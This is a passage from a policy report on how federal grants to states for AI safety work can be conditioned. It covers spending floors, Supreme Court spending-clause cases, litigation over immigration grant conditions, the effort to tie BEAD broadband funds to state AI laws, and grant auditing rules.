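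Recipients may also spend less on whatever the floor does not cover. *Supplanting or Supplementing?* (Lee, 2026) compared school districts from 2008 to 2017 that were just above and just below the poverty level at which an additional Title I payment begins. It found no clear sign that districts above the line had less state and local operating money, which state rules by then protected more strongly. But they spent 6 to 7 percent less on buildings and other capital, which those rules mostly did not cover.

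Lee interprets this as substitution that had moved to a less regulated part of the budget. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because the extra Title I money was about $8 per pupil and the difference in capital spending was $71 to $85. Districts above the line also had more students, so something other than the grant may be involved. Substitution is still worth guarding against in an AI program, where a floor on salaries would leave a state free to cut its testing contracts.

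A no-supplanting rule applies to individual costs, not total spending. The first large pandemic relief law barred states from using its money for expenses already in their most recent budget. An auditor can check that against a single document, but the test works only once, because a state can leave whatever it expects the grant to cover out of its next budget. For many years, Title I auditors presumed supplanting if a district used the grant for a service that another law required, that the district had paid for with its own money the year before, or that it provided to other children with its own money. A district could rebut the presumption by showing that it would have had to drop the service without the grant.

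These tests discouraged good uses as well as bad ones, since the safest purchase was something separate and obviously extra. In 2015 Congress stopped testing individual purchases. A district must now show that its method of dividing state and local money among schools gives each Title I school what it would have received without the program. This does not stop the district from reducing the amount to be divided. Both kinds of rule also need someone to check compliance. LEAA banned supplanting too, and the main evidence that recipients obeyed was what they told surveyors.

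### The penalty for starting early

Rules based on past spending restrict states that already fund AI safety more than states that don't. If two states each receive $5 million, and only one was already spending $4 million a year on AI safety, a maintenance-of-effort rule requires that state to keep spending $4 million a year of its own money, while the other can run its whole program on federal money. A no-supplanting rule prevents the first state from charging its existing testers to the grant, but the second can hire people to do identical work and charge all of them to it. California and New York, which are already building AI offices, would be in the first state's position.

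A legislature that expects such a grant has a reason to delay its own spending, because every dollar it spends beforehand may become a permanent obligation. Congress can remove that incentive by choosing a base year from before the bill was introduced, though the states that started early would still have larger obligations. A rule tied to the previous year's spending also penalizes unusual purchases. If the first state bought $3 million of testing equipment on top of its normal $4 million, a 90 percent rule would require it to spend $6.3 million the next year. Using average spending over several years would reduce this penalty.

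Congress could also require early states to maintain only part of their past spending. If the requirement were half, the first state would have to keep spending $2 million of its own money, for a total of $7 million with the grant. This rule would be fairer, but it would leave safety spending $2 million a year lower than a rule requiring the state to maintain all its past spending.

A match costs a state less if its existing spending counts toward it. Suppose states must match a $5 million federal grant dollar for dollar, and one state already spends $4 million on AI safety while another spends nothing. The first state needs to add only $1 million to draw the full grant, which would bring its total to $10 million. The second state would have to find the whole $5 million, and it might take less of the grant or refuse it. Congress could phase in the match over several years for states starting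 from nothing, as long as it published the schedule before the first award so that no state gained by delaying.

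## Which conditions a federal funder may lawfully attach

Earmarks, matching requirements and spending floors bind a state only if the funder had the legal power to impose them. Congress cannot order a state legislature to pass a law or order state officials to run a federal program, but it can pay a state that agrees to do so. This is lawful because the state can refuse the money, so judges ask whether it had a real and informed choice. They also ask whether Congress or an agency wrote the condition, because the power to spend belongs to Congress and an agency can impose only the conditions that Congress has authorized.

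### Three Supreme Court cases

In *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), the Supreme Court compared a federal grant to a contract and held that a state cannot knowingly accept terms that Congress has not stated unambiguously. Pennhurst was a Pennsylvania institution for people with intellectual disabilities, where residents suffered abuse and neglect. A 1975 federal law gave states grants for disability services and included a "bill of rights" that declared a right to appropriate treatment in the least restrictive setting. Residents argued that Pennsylvania owed them this treatment because it had taken the grants. The Court disagreed, and also doubted that Congress had meant to impose so costly a duty in return for the $1.6 million Pennsylvania received in 1976.

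A clear condition can still fail if it has too little to do with the grant. A 1984 law required the transportation secretary to withhold 5 percent of federal highway money from any state where people under 21 could buy alcohol. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, sued. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) the Court upheld the law without deciding whether Congress could have set a national drinking age directly. It found the condition related to highway spending because young people were driving to neighboring states to drink. It also considered the possible loss of 5 percent only mild encouragement. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor argued in dissent that Congress could tell states how to build highways with the money, but that the chance of drinkers using the roads did not justify requiring a drinking age of 21.

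In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), seven justices found that Congress had used a coercive threat. The Affordable Care Act required states to extend Medicaid to nearly all adults under 65 with incomes up to 133 percent of the poverty line. A state that refused could lose all its federal Medicaid money, which came to more than 10 percent of the average state's budget. South Dakota had risked less than half of 1 percent of its budget. The Court let states decline the expansion and keep their existing Medicaid money. It did not set a percentage at which pressure becomes coercion, so the law between those two figures remains uncertain.

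*Dole* also requires that the spending serve the general welfare and that the condition not make a state violate another part of the Constitution. Congress rarely fails these tests.

### What an agency may add by itself

Those cases concerned conditions that Congress had written into law. When an agency adds a condition, a court first looks for a statute that allows it. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges have had to interpret that statute themselves instead of deferring to the agency's reasonable reading. McGrail (2026) explains in *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles* that clear notice also depends on statutory authority, because a state must be able to find a condition in the statute or in rules that the statute clearly authorizes. An agency that lacks the power to impose a condition therefore cannot make it lawful by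 announcing it clearly.

Congress's power to attach conditions exceeds an agency's by the most in formula grants. Suppose the formula entitles the hypothetical state to its $10 million for AI work, but the federal agency pays only states that adopt its model rules for buying AI. If the state refuses, the agency has replaced the share that Congress chose with zero. Congress itself could write the same requirement into the law.

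An agency has more room to set conditions on a competitive grant than on a formula grant, because it has to choose among applicants. Two 2019 decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, illustrate the difference. The court let the Justice Department give extra points to applicants for police-hiring grants who promised to cooperate with immigration enforcement, but it stopped the department from requiring much the same cooperation from Los Angeles as a condition of a formula grant.

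### The Byrne grants and the 2017 immigration conditions

That formula grant was the Edward Byrne Memorial Justice Assistance Grant, a successor to the LEAA grants. The Justice Department divides it according to population and violent crime. LEAA had seldom used its authority over states, but in 2017 the Justice Department tried to use authority that most courts thought it lacked.

The National League of Cities' *Second Circuit Rules Against Cities and States in Sanctuary Jurisdictions Case* (2020) describes three conditions that the attorney general added. Recipients had to comply with a federal law against restricting communication with immigration authorities about people's citizenship, tell those authorities the release dates of undocumented prisoners, and let immigration officers see prisoners in custody.

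States and cities sued, arguing that Congress had not authorized the conditions. The department relied on general phrases in the Byrne statute, which requires applicants to certify that they will comply with "all other applicable Federal laws" and coordinate with affected agencies. Four appeals courts ruled against some or all of the conditions. Judges in several of these cases read "applicable" laws to mean laws that govern grant recipients because they are grant recipients. Otherwise the department could have made compliance with any federal statute a condition. Congress had also written specific penalties for Byrne recipients, such as a 10 percent cut for states that do not follow federal standards for sex-offender registries. It would be odd for Congress to limit that penalty to 10 percent but let the attorney general withhold entire grants over other conditions without saying so.

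In February 2020 the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, upheld all three conditions in *New York v. United States Department of Justice*. The judges reasoned that the conditions made applicants satisfy requirements that Congress had already imposed. According to the passage quoted in Steptoe's *Second Circuit Reverses Judge Ramos on Sanctuary Cities*, they also rejected the argument that the conditions intruded on powers reserved to the states, because the federal government has broad power over immigration. The court's reading was most plausible for the certification, since "all other applicable Federal laws" is a broad phrase. It was weaker for the other two conditions, because the court had to derive specific duties that no statute mentioned from a general duty to coordinate.

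In their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2020), the losing states told the Supreme Court that the Second Circuit's ruling had improperly turned a mandatory formula grant into a discretionary one. According to WHYY's *Court sides with Trump in 'sanctuary cities' grant fight*, the Justice Department expected the decision to have limited effect because the challengers could point to contrary rulings elsewhere. The Supreme Court never resolved the split. After Joe Biden took office, the parties agreed to drop the petitions, the Court dismissed them in March 2021, and the department removed the conditions. The ruling still binds trial judges in the Second Circuit's three states.

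### New conditions in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration attached immigration conditions to far more money. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy applied them to all of his department's grants, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) applied them to emergency and disaster grants, and the Justice Department applied them to grants for crime victims. States challenged all three in federal court in Rhode Island.

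Chief Judge John McConnell permanently barred the conditions in the transportation case in November 2025. In *Memorandum and Order* (2025), he described the question as whether the executive branch could "leverage all federal transportation funding" to compel cooperation. He had held in an earlier order, quoted by Reason (2025), that Congress appropriated the money "for transportation purposes, not immigration enforcement purposes".

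Judge William Smith had already ruled against DHS that September. According to Carrier Management (2025), he called the conditions "coercive, ambiguous, unrelated to the purpose of the federal grants", so they failed the tests from all three Supreme Court cases. Lack of authority to impose the conditions is probably the safer ground for such rulings, since the Supreme Court has said little about when a funding threat smaller than the one in the Medicaid case is coercive.

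The Justice Department dropped its conditions on crime-victim money in October 2025, but in 2026 it attached them to other grants, including the Byrne grants. As described in *Federal judge blocks Trump administration from tying police grants to immigration enforcement* (Knapp, 2026), they largely repeated those of 2017. On November 4, 2026, McConnell ruled that the department had exceeded its authority and permanently barred it from enforcing the conditions against the states that sued. New Jersey's Byrne allocation for fiscal year 2025 was about $4.2 million, far too little for a strong coercion argument under the Medicaid case. New York, Connecticut and Vermont joined the suit in Rhode Island, whose appeals court had rejected the 2017 conditions, and so avoided the precedent in their own circuit, which favored the government.

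In the case that examined an agency's powers in most detail, 31 local governments and agencies sued over conditions that the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and the Department of Transportation had added to grants after awarding them. HUD barred recipients of homelessness grants from using them to promote "gender ideology", elective abortion or illegal immigration. It also told them to check people's immigration status through a federal system called SAVE or an approved equivalent.

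In *County of King v. Turner* (2026), the government relied on a clause in the homelessness law that lets HUD set other terms to run the program in "an effective and efficient manner". Judge McKeown, writing for two of the three Ninth Circuit judges, held that HUD could add only terms of a similar kind to the seven specific duties listed before the clause, such as reporting on a project's progress and accounting for matching money.

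The government also argued that the conditions mostly repeated existing law. McKeown agreed that an agency may do that, but found that these conditions went much further. For example, a case manager who used a transgender client's chosen name while arranging shelter might be "promoting gender ideology", although the homelessness law allows the service. The government replied that nobody had yet enforced the conditions this way, but she held that judges must consider the power an agency claims, whether or not it has used it.

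The court let the agencies require recipients to obey anti-discrimination law in federally funded programs, but not in the recipients' other activities. It also rejected a clause that made recipients agree in advance that compliance was "material" to payment, which would have made it easier to sue them for fraud and collect triple damages. It objected to the SAVE condition partly because HUD had not defined an "equivalent" system, so recipients could not know what they were accepting.

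Judge Patrick Bumatay agreed that the anti-discrimination conditions needed narrowing but would have upheld the others. He argued that Congress had given HUD broad discretion, and that money spent on unrelated political causes can't be spent on housing homeless people. This is a good defense of conditions that keep money on a program's purpose, but a weaker one of HUD's conditions, which could also penalize the way recipients delivered services that Congress had approved.

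The government has also argued that some of these suits belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract and other money claims against the United States. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in April 2025, when it let the Education Department stop paying certain teacher-training grants while a lawsuit continued. The argument is stronger when a state wants money from a canceled grant than when it objects to a condition before accepting a grant. But in July 2026 Judge Indira Talwani ruled that federal agencies cannot end existing grants solely because their priorities have changed, according to the Maryland Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brown Wins Ruling Protecting Billions in Critical Federal Funding* (2026).

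States have had to defend some of their victories in court. DHS put nearly identical conditions on its 2026 grants, and the government accused the states of trying to stretch the 2025 injunction to cover them (Lotshaw, *Feds Say States Can't Use 2025 Order To Block Grant Terms*, 2026). The court sided with the states on November 9, according to *Attorney General Bonta Blocks Trump Administration's Latest Attempt* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

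In *Trump Loses Two More Sanctuary City Cases* (2026), Ilya Somin, a law professor who opposes the conditions, describes a long string of similar defeats going back to Trump's first term. The pattern is strong, but the law is not settled nationally. The transportation ruling came from a trial judge and does not bind other judges, although ENR's *DOJ Abandons Appeal, Cementing Ruling on DOT Grant Conditions* called the limits settled law after the government filed a notice of appeal but did not pursue it. The Byrne ruling protects only the states that sued, and the Ninth Circuit decided only whether to block the conditions while the housing and transportation case continues. Another appeals court could still follow the Second Circuit and give the Supreme Court a reason to take up the question it left open in 2021.

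### Four conditions on an AI grant

Suppose the law behind the same hypothetical grant lets the agency set terms needed to run it effectively and efficiently. The $10 million would be 0.05 percent of a $20 billion state budget, so coercion would not be a serious objection to any condition on it. Coercion could become a problem if Congress instead threatened to withhold Medicaid or highway money.

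Congress could easily require states to spend the whole grant on testing. An agency could define what counts as a test, but it cannot limit states to testing if the law lets them choose among testing, auditing and incident response.

An agency could probably require states to adopt a named risk standard for the AI systems that the grant pays to test, but the Ninth Circuit's ruling suggests that it could not extend the requirement to everything a state runs. Naming a dated version of the standard would give states clear notice of their obligation, whereas requiring "the latest version" or "an equivalent" would leave part of it to later federal decisions.

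An agency could probably require incident reports from funded projects, because they resemble the progress reports that grant laws commonly require. But requiring a state to pass a law that makes private companies report incidents would need a clear decision by Congress.

The hardest condition to defend is one that requires a state to repeal an AI law or stop enforcing it. Congress could probably attach this condition to an AI grant if it identified the laws in question, because the Court in *Dole* accepted a looser connection between a condition and the grant's purpose than Justice O'Connor wanted in her dissent. The same condition on road money would be more vulnerable. An agency would need statutory authority to impose the condition itself, and general language about efficiency does not provide it. The attempt to tie broadband money to state AI laws raises this problem.

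The table gives the likely outcome for each condition on this small formula grant.

| Condition | Clear in advance? | Related to the grant? | If Congress writes it | If the agency adds it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend the money on testing | Yes, if the law defines testing | Yes | Lawful | Probably unlawful if the law lets states choose other uses |
| Adopt a named risk standard | Yes for a dated version, less so for "the latest" or "an equivalent" | Yes for funded systems, less so for all state systems | Lawful | Probably lawful for funded systems only |
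| Report incidents | Yes, if the law or the terms define an incident | Yes | Lawful | Probably lawful for funded projects, but not as a duty to regulate companies |
| Repeal or stop enforcing a state AI law | Only if the law identifies which state laws count | Probably | Probably lawful | Almost certainly unlawful |

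## The attempt to tie broadband money to state AI laws

In 2025 Republicans in Washington tried twice to use federal money to stop states from regulating AI. Senate Republicans first wrote a condition into a budget bill. After the Senate removed it, President Donald Trump ordered an agency to impose a similar condition without new legislation. Both attempts relied on the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 to bring high-speed internet to places that lack it.

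### How half the broadband money came to be unspent

The BEAD law (*Grants for broadband deployment* in the U.S. Code) divides $42.45 billion among the states by formula. Each state starts with $100 million. A tenth of the total is divided by how many unserved locations each state has in areas where building is expensive, and nearly all the rest by how many it has overall. An unserved location is a home or business without reliable service of at least 25 megabits per second for downloads and 3 for uploads. Internet providers then compete for each state's money. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, must approve a state's plans before the state can draw most of its money.

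The law also lets states pay for things other than construction, such as mapping and affordable devices. But in June 2025, as McGrail recounts, NTIA withdrew its approval for these "non-deployment" uses. It also voided the final building plans it had already approved and made states hold new competitions under rules friendlier to satellite and wireless companies. The new plans cost far less. Nebraska received about $57 million of its original $405 million, according to Bamer's *Feds offer new agreement framework for states working with satellite providers*. Nationally, about $21 billion, half the program, had no approved use, so the administration could threaten to withhold it without stopping any construction.

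### The Senate proposal of 2025

The Senate Commerce Committee's part of the 2025 budget bill would have given the BEAD broadband program $500 million in new money, on the condition that states pause enforcement of their AI laws for ten years. The pause covered any law that "limits, restricts, or otherwise regulates" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's chair, said the condition applied only to the new money. If he was right, a state could have kept enforcing its AI laws by giving up its share of the $500 million, which averaged $10 million per state.

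Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, disagreed, arguing in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the condition applied to the whole program. Her argument depends on when a government "obligates", or legally commits, money, which happens twice in a grant that passes through a state. NTIA had already obligated BEAD money to the states, but the states had not yet obligated any to providers. The bill would have blocked further obligations "under this section", including those to providers, until the state certified that it was complying with the pause. Cantwell read "this section" as the entire BEAD statute.

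Utah had a $317 million allocation and a law requiring businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with generative AI. On Cantwell's reading, Utah could not have paid any provider until it agreed to stop enforcing that law, even if it wanted none of the new money. NTIA could also have canceled Utah's award and reissued it with the condition attached.

Cantwell was campaigning against the provision, but the wording she quoted supports her reading. A court might still have sided with the states, because a grant condition must be unambiguous. A state would have had to risk its whole allocation to find out. The question never reached a court. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote on the provision, and the Senate struck it 99 to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2025).

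### The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed his order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on December 11, 2025. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish an evaluation identifying "onerous" state AI laws. In the same period, NTIA had to issue a notice making states with such laws ineligible for non-deployment money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", though not for construction grants.

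The order does not define "onerous". It requires the evaluation to include, at a minimum, laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. Commerce could add others. The only example the order names is a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. The order protects state rules on child safety, data centers and the government's own use of AI, but only from the national legislation that it tells the president's advisers to draft. It does not extend that protection to a state's broadband money.

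Under a second instruction, agencies across the government had to consider whether they could attach conditions on state AI laws to their discretionary grants. A state would have to agree not to enact a conflicting AI law or, if it already had one, sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasted. Agencies have more legal room to attach conditions to these grants than to a formula grant like BEAD. If an agency offered discretionary grants for AI safety, a state might have to stop enforcing its AI safety law to receive one.

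### Whether NTIA could impose the condition

NTIA may approve a state's plan only if the proposed use of the money is on a list of permitted uses, is in "the public interest" and serves the purposes of the act. The administration's case relies on the last two conditions being broad. It argues that AI applications need fast connections, so state laws that hold back AI reduce demand for the networks BEAD pays for and make them less valuable. Arielle Roth, the head of NTIA, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that broadband and AI have a "symbiotic relationship", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Sean Conway, a former NTIA general counsel, told Broadband Breakfast that the law gives the agency's chief a lot of leeway and that a challenge on those grounds could be difficult.

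Broadband grants have little factual link to state AI laws. A rural household without usable internet service has reason to want it whether or not its state regulates AI. The administration had also just made it easier for projects without fiber to win BEAD grants. Drew Garner of the Benton Institute for Broadband & Society, which opposed that change, thought it was inconsistent with wanting the program to promote AI.

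McGrail, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and a former Commerce Department adviser, bases his first argument against the condition on the funding formula. NTIA can reject a wasteful plan, but Congress told it to use the same kind of formula to redistribute any money a state fails to use. He argues that this rule would serve little purpose if NTIA could deny a state its money over an unrelated policy.

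He reads "public interest" narrowly because the law requires NTIA to judge the "use of funds proposed", and a state's AI law is not a use of funds. The list of permitted uses ends with any use NTIA finds necessary to advance the program's goals. A court that read this phrase as the Ninth Circuit read HUD's clause would limit it to uses like those listed before it, which concern connections, maps and devices. The administration's argument also has no obvious limit, since NTIA could equally refuse money to states that restrict cryptocurrency on the theory that cryptocurrency also increases internet traffic.

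If a court still found the law ambiguous, McGrail expects the ambiguity to favor the states. The BEAD law never mentions AI, and under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it claims power over a matter of vast economic and political significance.

States have two further arguments under the statute. First, it lists grounds on which NTIA may take money back from a state, such as poor performance, waste and fraud, and none of them concerns the state's other laws. NTIA does, however, keep any authority it has elsewhere. Second, once NTIA approves a state's final plan, it "shall make available" the rest of that state's allocation, and it had approved every plan by September 2026. The agency could reply that those plans covered only construction, so it has not yet approved any use for the remaining money.

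The states may never get to make these arguments, because the BEAD law severely limits court review. Only the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., may review NTIA's decisions, and it must uphold them unless it finds fraud, corruption, partiality or similar misconduct. Congress also exempted the program from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging an agency's decision as arbitrary. States could respond that a decision beyond NTIA's legal power is not a decision made under the BEAD law, but the Supreme Court has recently stressed that this kind of argument is available only in narrow circumstances.

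Judges are more reluctant to bar constitutional claims than statutory ones, so a state might have to recast its statutory argument as a claim that Congress never gave clear notice of the condition. A coercion argument would be weaker, because McGrail estimates that the money is 2 to 3 percent of annual spending even in the most exposed states. An agency's unlawful condition can therefore survive, and when Congress shields a grant program from the courts, it gives later administrations more room to add conditions.

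### What legislators did before any condition existed

The Commerce Department missed its March 2026 deadline. NTIA's chief of staff, Brooke Donilon, said that month that the agency wanted to target only a "handful" of laws that directly affected AI development, but she did not name them. Legislators were already reacting.

In Missouri, Senator Joe Nicola proposed a bill to ensure that a person or company was always liable for harm caused by an AI model. Colleagues warned that it could cost the state the roughly $900 million in broadband money it had left after construction. "It will literally cost us $900 million," Representative Louis Riggs said, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI BIll Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026), which drew on the Missouri Independent's reporting. Riggs was probably sincere, since he was also sponsoring a resolution urging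 NTIA to let Missouri spend the money as it had planned. Nicola said he would seek feedback from the White House to ease the opposition.

Louisiana is a less clear case. Representatives told Nola.com that they had pulled or stopped work on four bills after Governor Jeff Landry's office said the White House opposed the bills. Broadband Breakfast presents this as another effect of the threat to broadband money. But Republican legislators might have dropped the bills anyway because a Republican president and governor opposed them.

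The White House also lobbied states directly. In Utah, its Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a memo against a bill by Representative Doug Fiefia that would have required developers of the largest AI models to publish safety and child protection plans. Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order* reports that the memo called the bill "unfixable" and gave no legal reasons. The memo would have worked much the same way without BEAD grants.

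In the first weeks of 2026, lawmakers in Florida, Washington, Utah and Virginia still moved AI bills forward. Loren Furman, the head of Colorado's chamber of commerce, told Roll Call that she had not seen negotiators pay much attention to the order, even in talks over the law it criticized. Teri Olle, whose group had backed California's frontier AI law, knew of no concern there about losing BEAD money. Roll Call thought lawmakers aligned with the administration were more likely to take the threats seriously, and the reports from Missouri and Louisiana fit that view.

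The order's vagueness probably extended the threat to more bills than a written rule would have. If a Missouri legislator thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a liability bill would cost the state $900 million, the expected loss is $90 million, a high price for a bill with uncertain benefits. If Commerce had listed a handful of laws, most legislators could have seen that their own bills resembled none of them. States could also have challenged a published notice in court, whereas a judge would probably have found a lawsuit against an unwritten rule premature.

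But uncertainty also weakens a threat over time. If the legislator comes to think Missouri has only a 50% chance of ever being allowed to spend the money, the expected loss falls to $45 million. Holding back has not gotten states their money any sooner.

Nobody knows how many AI laws the threat prevented, because most bills fail in an ordinary year and the only evidence is what a few legislators told reporters. A better test would compare AI bills in states with a lot of unspent BEAD money with those in similar states that had little, before and after the order.

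### The money still waiting

States have waited for rules on how they may use the leftover money and for the notice on AI laws. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in April 2026 to expect the spending rules within a couple of months. In June Roth promised the spending rules by the end of the summer and told the House subcommittee that she had made "no final decision" on the AI notice. Representative Doris Matsui of California, a co-sponsor of a bill to repeal the executive order, objected that Congress had not made broadband money depend on whether a state regulates AI.

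On September 3 NTIA partly settled how states may use the leftover money. They may spend some of it on a new round of construction in places that lacked service but had not qualified for the earlier competitions. Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) explains that NTIA will cap each state's spending based on the number of newly eligible locations and the average cost per location in its approved plan. A state with 2,000 such locations and an average cost of $4,000 could spend about $8 million. The new round will therefore probably use only a small part of the $21 billion.

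NTIA postponed its decision on all other uses, and the notice did not settle which states would lose money over their AI laws. The next day the agency said further guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*).

Six senators from both parties wrote to Lutnick and Roth at the end of September, urging them to "promptly issue guidance". They wanted states to be able to spend the money on job training, telehealth and help for rural small businesses (Keith 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). Jeanne Shaheen and Susan Collins, a Republican, led the letter, and the four senators who joined them included Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, also a Republican. Shaheen represents New Hampshire, which has $18.6 million for construction and nearly $200 million on hold.

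Even the construction round started late. NTIA had said it would send states their location lists on September 3, but Neenan (2026), in *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations*, reported that the lists went out in early November. The process then takes about nine months. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that Commerce had issued either the AI notice or the rules for other uses.

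### California accepts the money and disputes the terms

NTIA did attach a condition on state law to BEAD, but it concerns internet service, not AI. Condition 50 of its November 2025 grant terms restricts states from enforcing rate regulation and net neutrality rules, which require providers to treat internet traffic equally, against companies that take BEAD money. The restriction can also cover the companies' affiliates and their service outside BEAD-funded areas, according to a Benton Institute analysis cited in *Newsom Urged to Reject $1.4 Billion from BEAD over Net Neutrality* (Keith, 2026). The restriction can last up to 14 years.

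States without such rules lose little by agreeing to this, but California has the country's strongest net neutrality law. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, estimated that accepting the terms could cost Californians up to $16 billion through 2040, about 11 times the $1.4 billion the state would receive. Consumer groups urged Governor Gavin Newsom to refuse the money or go to court.

On November 3, 2026, California became the last state to accept its award (Johnson, 2026, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*). At the same time, it told the Commerce Department that the terms were vague and did not override state law. John Reynolds, president of the state's utilities commission, wrote that unconstitutional or unauthorized conditions could not bind the commission, according to UA.News' *California accepts $1.42 billion with reservations over state laws*, which summarizes an Ars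 Technica report. NTIA replied that the grant terms were the whole agreement and that the letter was not part of it. *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) described the administration as giving California's concerns little weight.

Reynolds also pointed out that the commission cannot stop other state bodies from enforcing California's laws. A condition about AI laws would have the same weakness, because the office that signs a grant agreement seldom controls the attorney general or the legislature. Its promise not to enforce a law may have little effect unless they agree to it too.

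California's objection has limited its own gains because the state will not sign contracts with providers until it settles the dispute, so the construction money cannot reach them. The state may sue if NTIA does not change its position. California also has less to lose than Missouri from the threatened AI condition. Its plan uses $1.42 billion of a possible $1.86 billion, leaving about $440 million, which is roughly half of Missouri's remainder and a far smaller share of the state's budget.

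### When states add conditions of their own

In November 2026 NTIA objected to conditions that the states, as intermediaries, had placed on providers. SpaceX had won about $738 million to serve about 476,000 locations with its Starlink satellites, or some $1,550 per location. But it could not agree on contracts with many state broadband offices, which wanted financial reports and penalties for default. Some states wanted SpaceX to pay for a replacement provider if it failed to serve a location. The company replied that this liability could be "tens of times higher" than the payments, because its bids were lower than any ground-based provider could match. It also said it had few invoices to show, since it builds and launches its own satellites.

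Earlier in 2026 NTIA had refused to exempt SpaceX from such terms. But on November 23 it announced that the company would serve the locations without a subsidy under a new model contract, according to *SpaceX Declines BEAD Winnings, Wants to Serve Locations at No Cost* (Neenan, 2026). The contract keeps the performance tests and minimum service requirements but drops the financial terms. A state must sign it or hold a new competition for SpaceX's locations, with spending capped at an amount "comparable" to the company's original bids. An agency official said the contracts that some states had already signed with SpaceX were no longer an option.

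*Starlink Giving Up All BEAD Money But Keeping Locations* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) quotes the official blaming states for "layering additional requirements that aren't in our rules". This was only partly fair. The BEAD law itself requires every state to include reasonable terms in its contracts for recovering money if a provider does not perform. But the states' penalties went further if they made SpaceX pay for a replacement. Fifty different versions of such terms also burden a company working in every state, and a firm that tested AI systems for many states would have the same complaint.

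Dropping the financial terms makes some sense once SpaceX takes no money, because a state then has no grant to recover. But the state still gives up the chance to use BEAD money to bring in a competitor at those locations, and BEAD commitments can last up to 14 years. Garner called the result "a contract states can't enforce and, given NTIA's rebid price cap, can't refuse" (Neenan, 2026, *Fiber ISPs, Advocates Don't Like SpaceX's BEAD Deal*). NTIA thought Amazon's satellites or a wireless company might match SpaceX's price, and several states were considering a new competition.

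The service tests matter more without penalties. The testing company Ookla found that 40 percent of SpaceX's American subscribers could get BEAD-standard speeds in the first half of 2026, up from less than 19 percent a year earlier. That figure covers the whole country, and SpaceX says it already exceeds the requirements in its BEAD areas. In Nebraska, where satellites make up about 23 percent of the BEAD plan, the state broadband office was still deciding in late November whether to sign.

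## How a funder tracks money through the chain and enforces its conditions

The state broadband offices that argued with SpaceX wanted financial reports and default penalties partly because a state that passes on federal money is responsible for how others use it. The general rules for most federal grants are in the Uniform Guidance (2 CFR Part 200), which requires the intermediary to check the subrecipient and leaves the federal agency to check the intermediary.

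### Terms, reports and audits

In the hypothetical AI program, a state that wants to give its biggest city $7 million for testing must first confirm that the federal government has not barred the city from receiving awards. Under the rules in the eCFR, the state's agreement with the city must identify the federal grant, give the amount and include every requirement that comes with the money. The state may add other requirements. If Congress made publishing test results a condition of the money and the state left it out of the agreement, the state would be in breach and might have no way to make the city publish.

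The state must also judge how likely the city is to commit fraud or break the terms. It should consider the city's experience with similar grants, its past audits, any new staff or systems, and any monitoring that a federal agency already does. These factors would not help the state tell riskier cities from safer ones in the first years of an AI program, when almost every testing office would be new. If the state judges the risk to be high, it can add special conditions, such as paying the city only after it has done the work, but it must tell the federal agency about them. These notices are one of the few ways the agency learns early about trouble in a particular city.

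During the project, the state must make sure the city corrects serious problems, and the state is responsible for whether the project achieves its goals. But apart from audits, the only evidence the state must routinely examine is the city's own reports. The state also reports its subawards to the federal government, but those filings would not reveal a gap like the one in the chatbot test.

The main outside check is the single audit, a yearly examination of an organization's accounts and its use of all its federal money. eCFR's *Audit Requirements* apply to any government, university or nonprofit that spends $1 million or more of federal money in a year. The threshold was $750,000 for fiscal years that began before October 2024, according to the Federal Audit Clearinghouse's *Is my organization required to conduct a Single Audit*. The organization hires an independent auditor, or a state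 or local audit office conducts the audit.

In the example, the state, the city and the university would all need an audit, but the firm that the city pays $4 million to test its systems would not, because it is a contractor. For-profit companies are exempt even when they are subrecipients, so the intermediary has to devise its own checks on them. Splitting the money into smaller awards also reduces audit coverage. If the state gave ten towns $700,000 each instead of giving one city $7 million, no town would need an audit unless it also had other federal money.

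Audits also arrive late. The report is due up to nine months after the fiscal year ends, and the federal agency then has six months to decide what to do about the findings. A decision on misuse in the first month of a fiscal year could therefore come more than two years later, by which time the city may have replaced the software the money was meant to test.

### Remedies, and who can use them

An agency that finds a breach can start by imposing special conditions. If it decides these cannot solve the problem, it can withhold payments until the recipient corrects the breach, refuse to cover the costs involved, suspend or end the grant, or deny further funding. It can also start proceedings to bar the recipient from federal awards. eCFR's *Remedies for noncompliance* gives a state the same powers over a city it funds, except that the state can only recommend barring the city.

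The federal agency normally uses these remedies against the state. If the city misuses $1 million, the agency bills the state, which then has to get the money back from the city.

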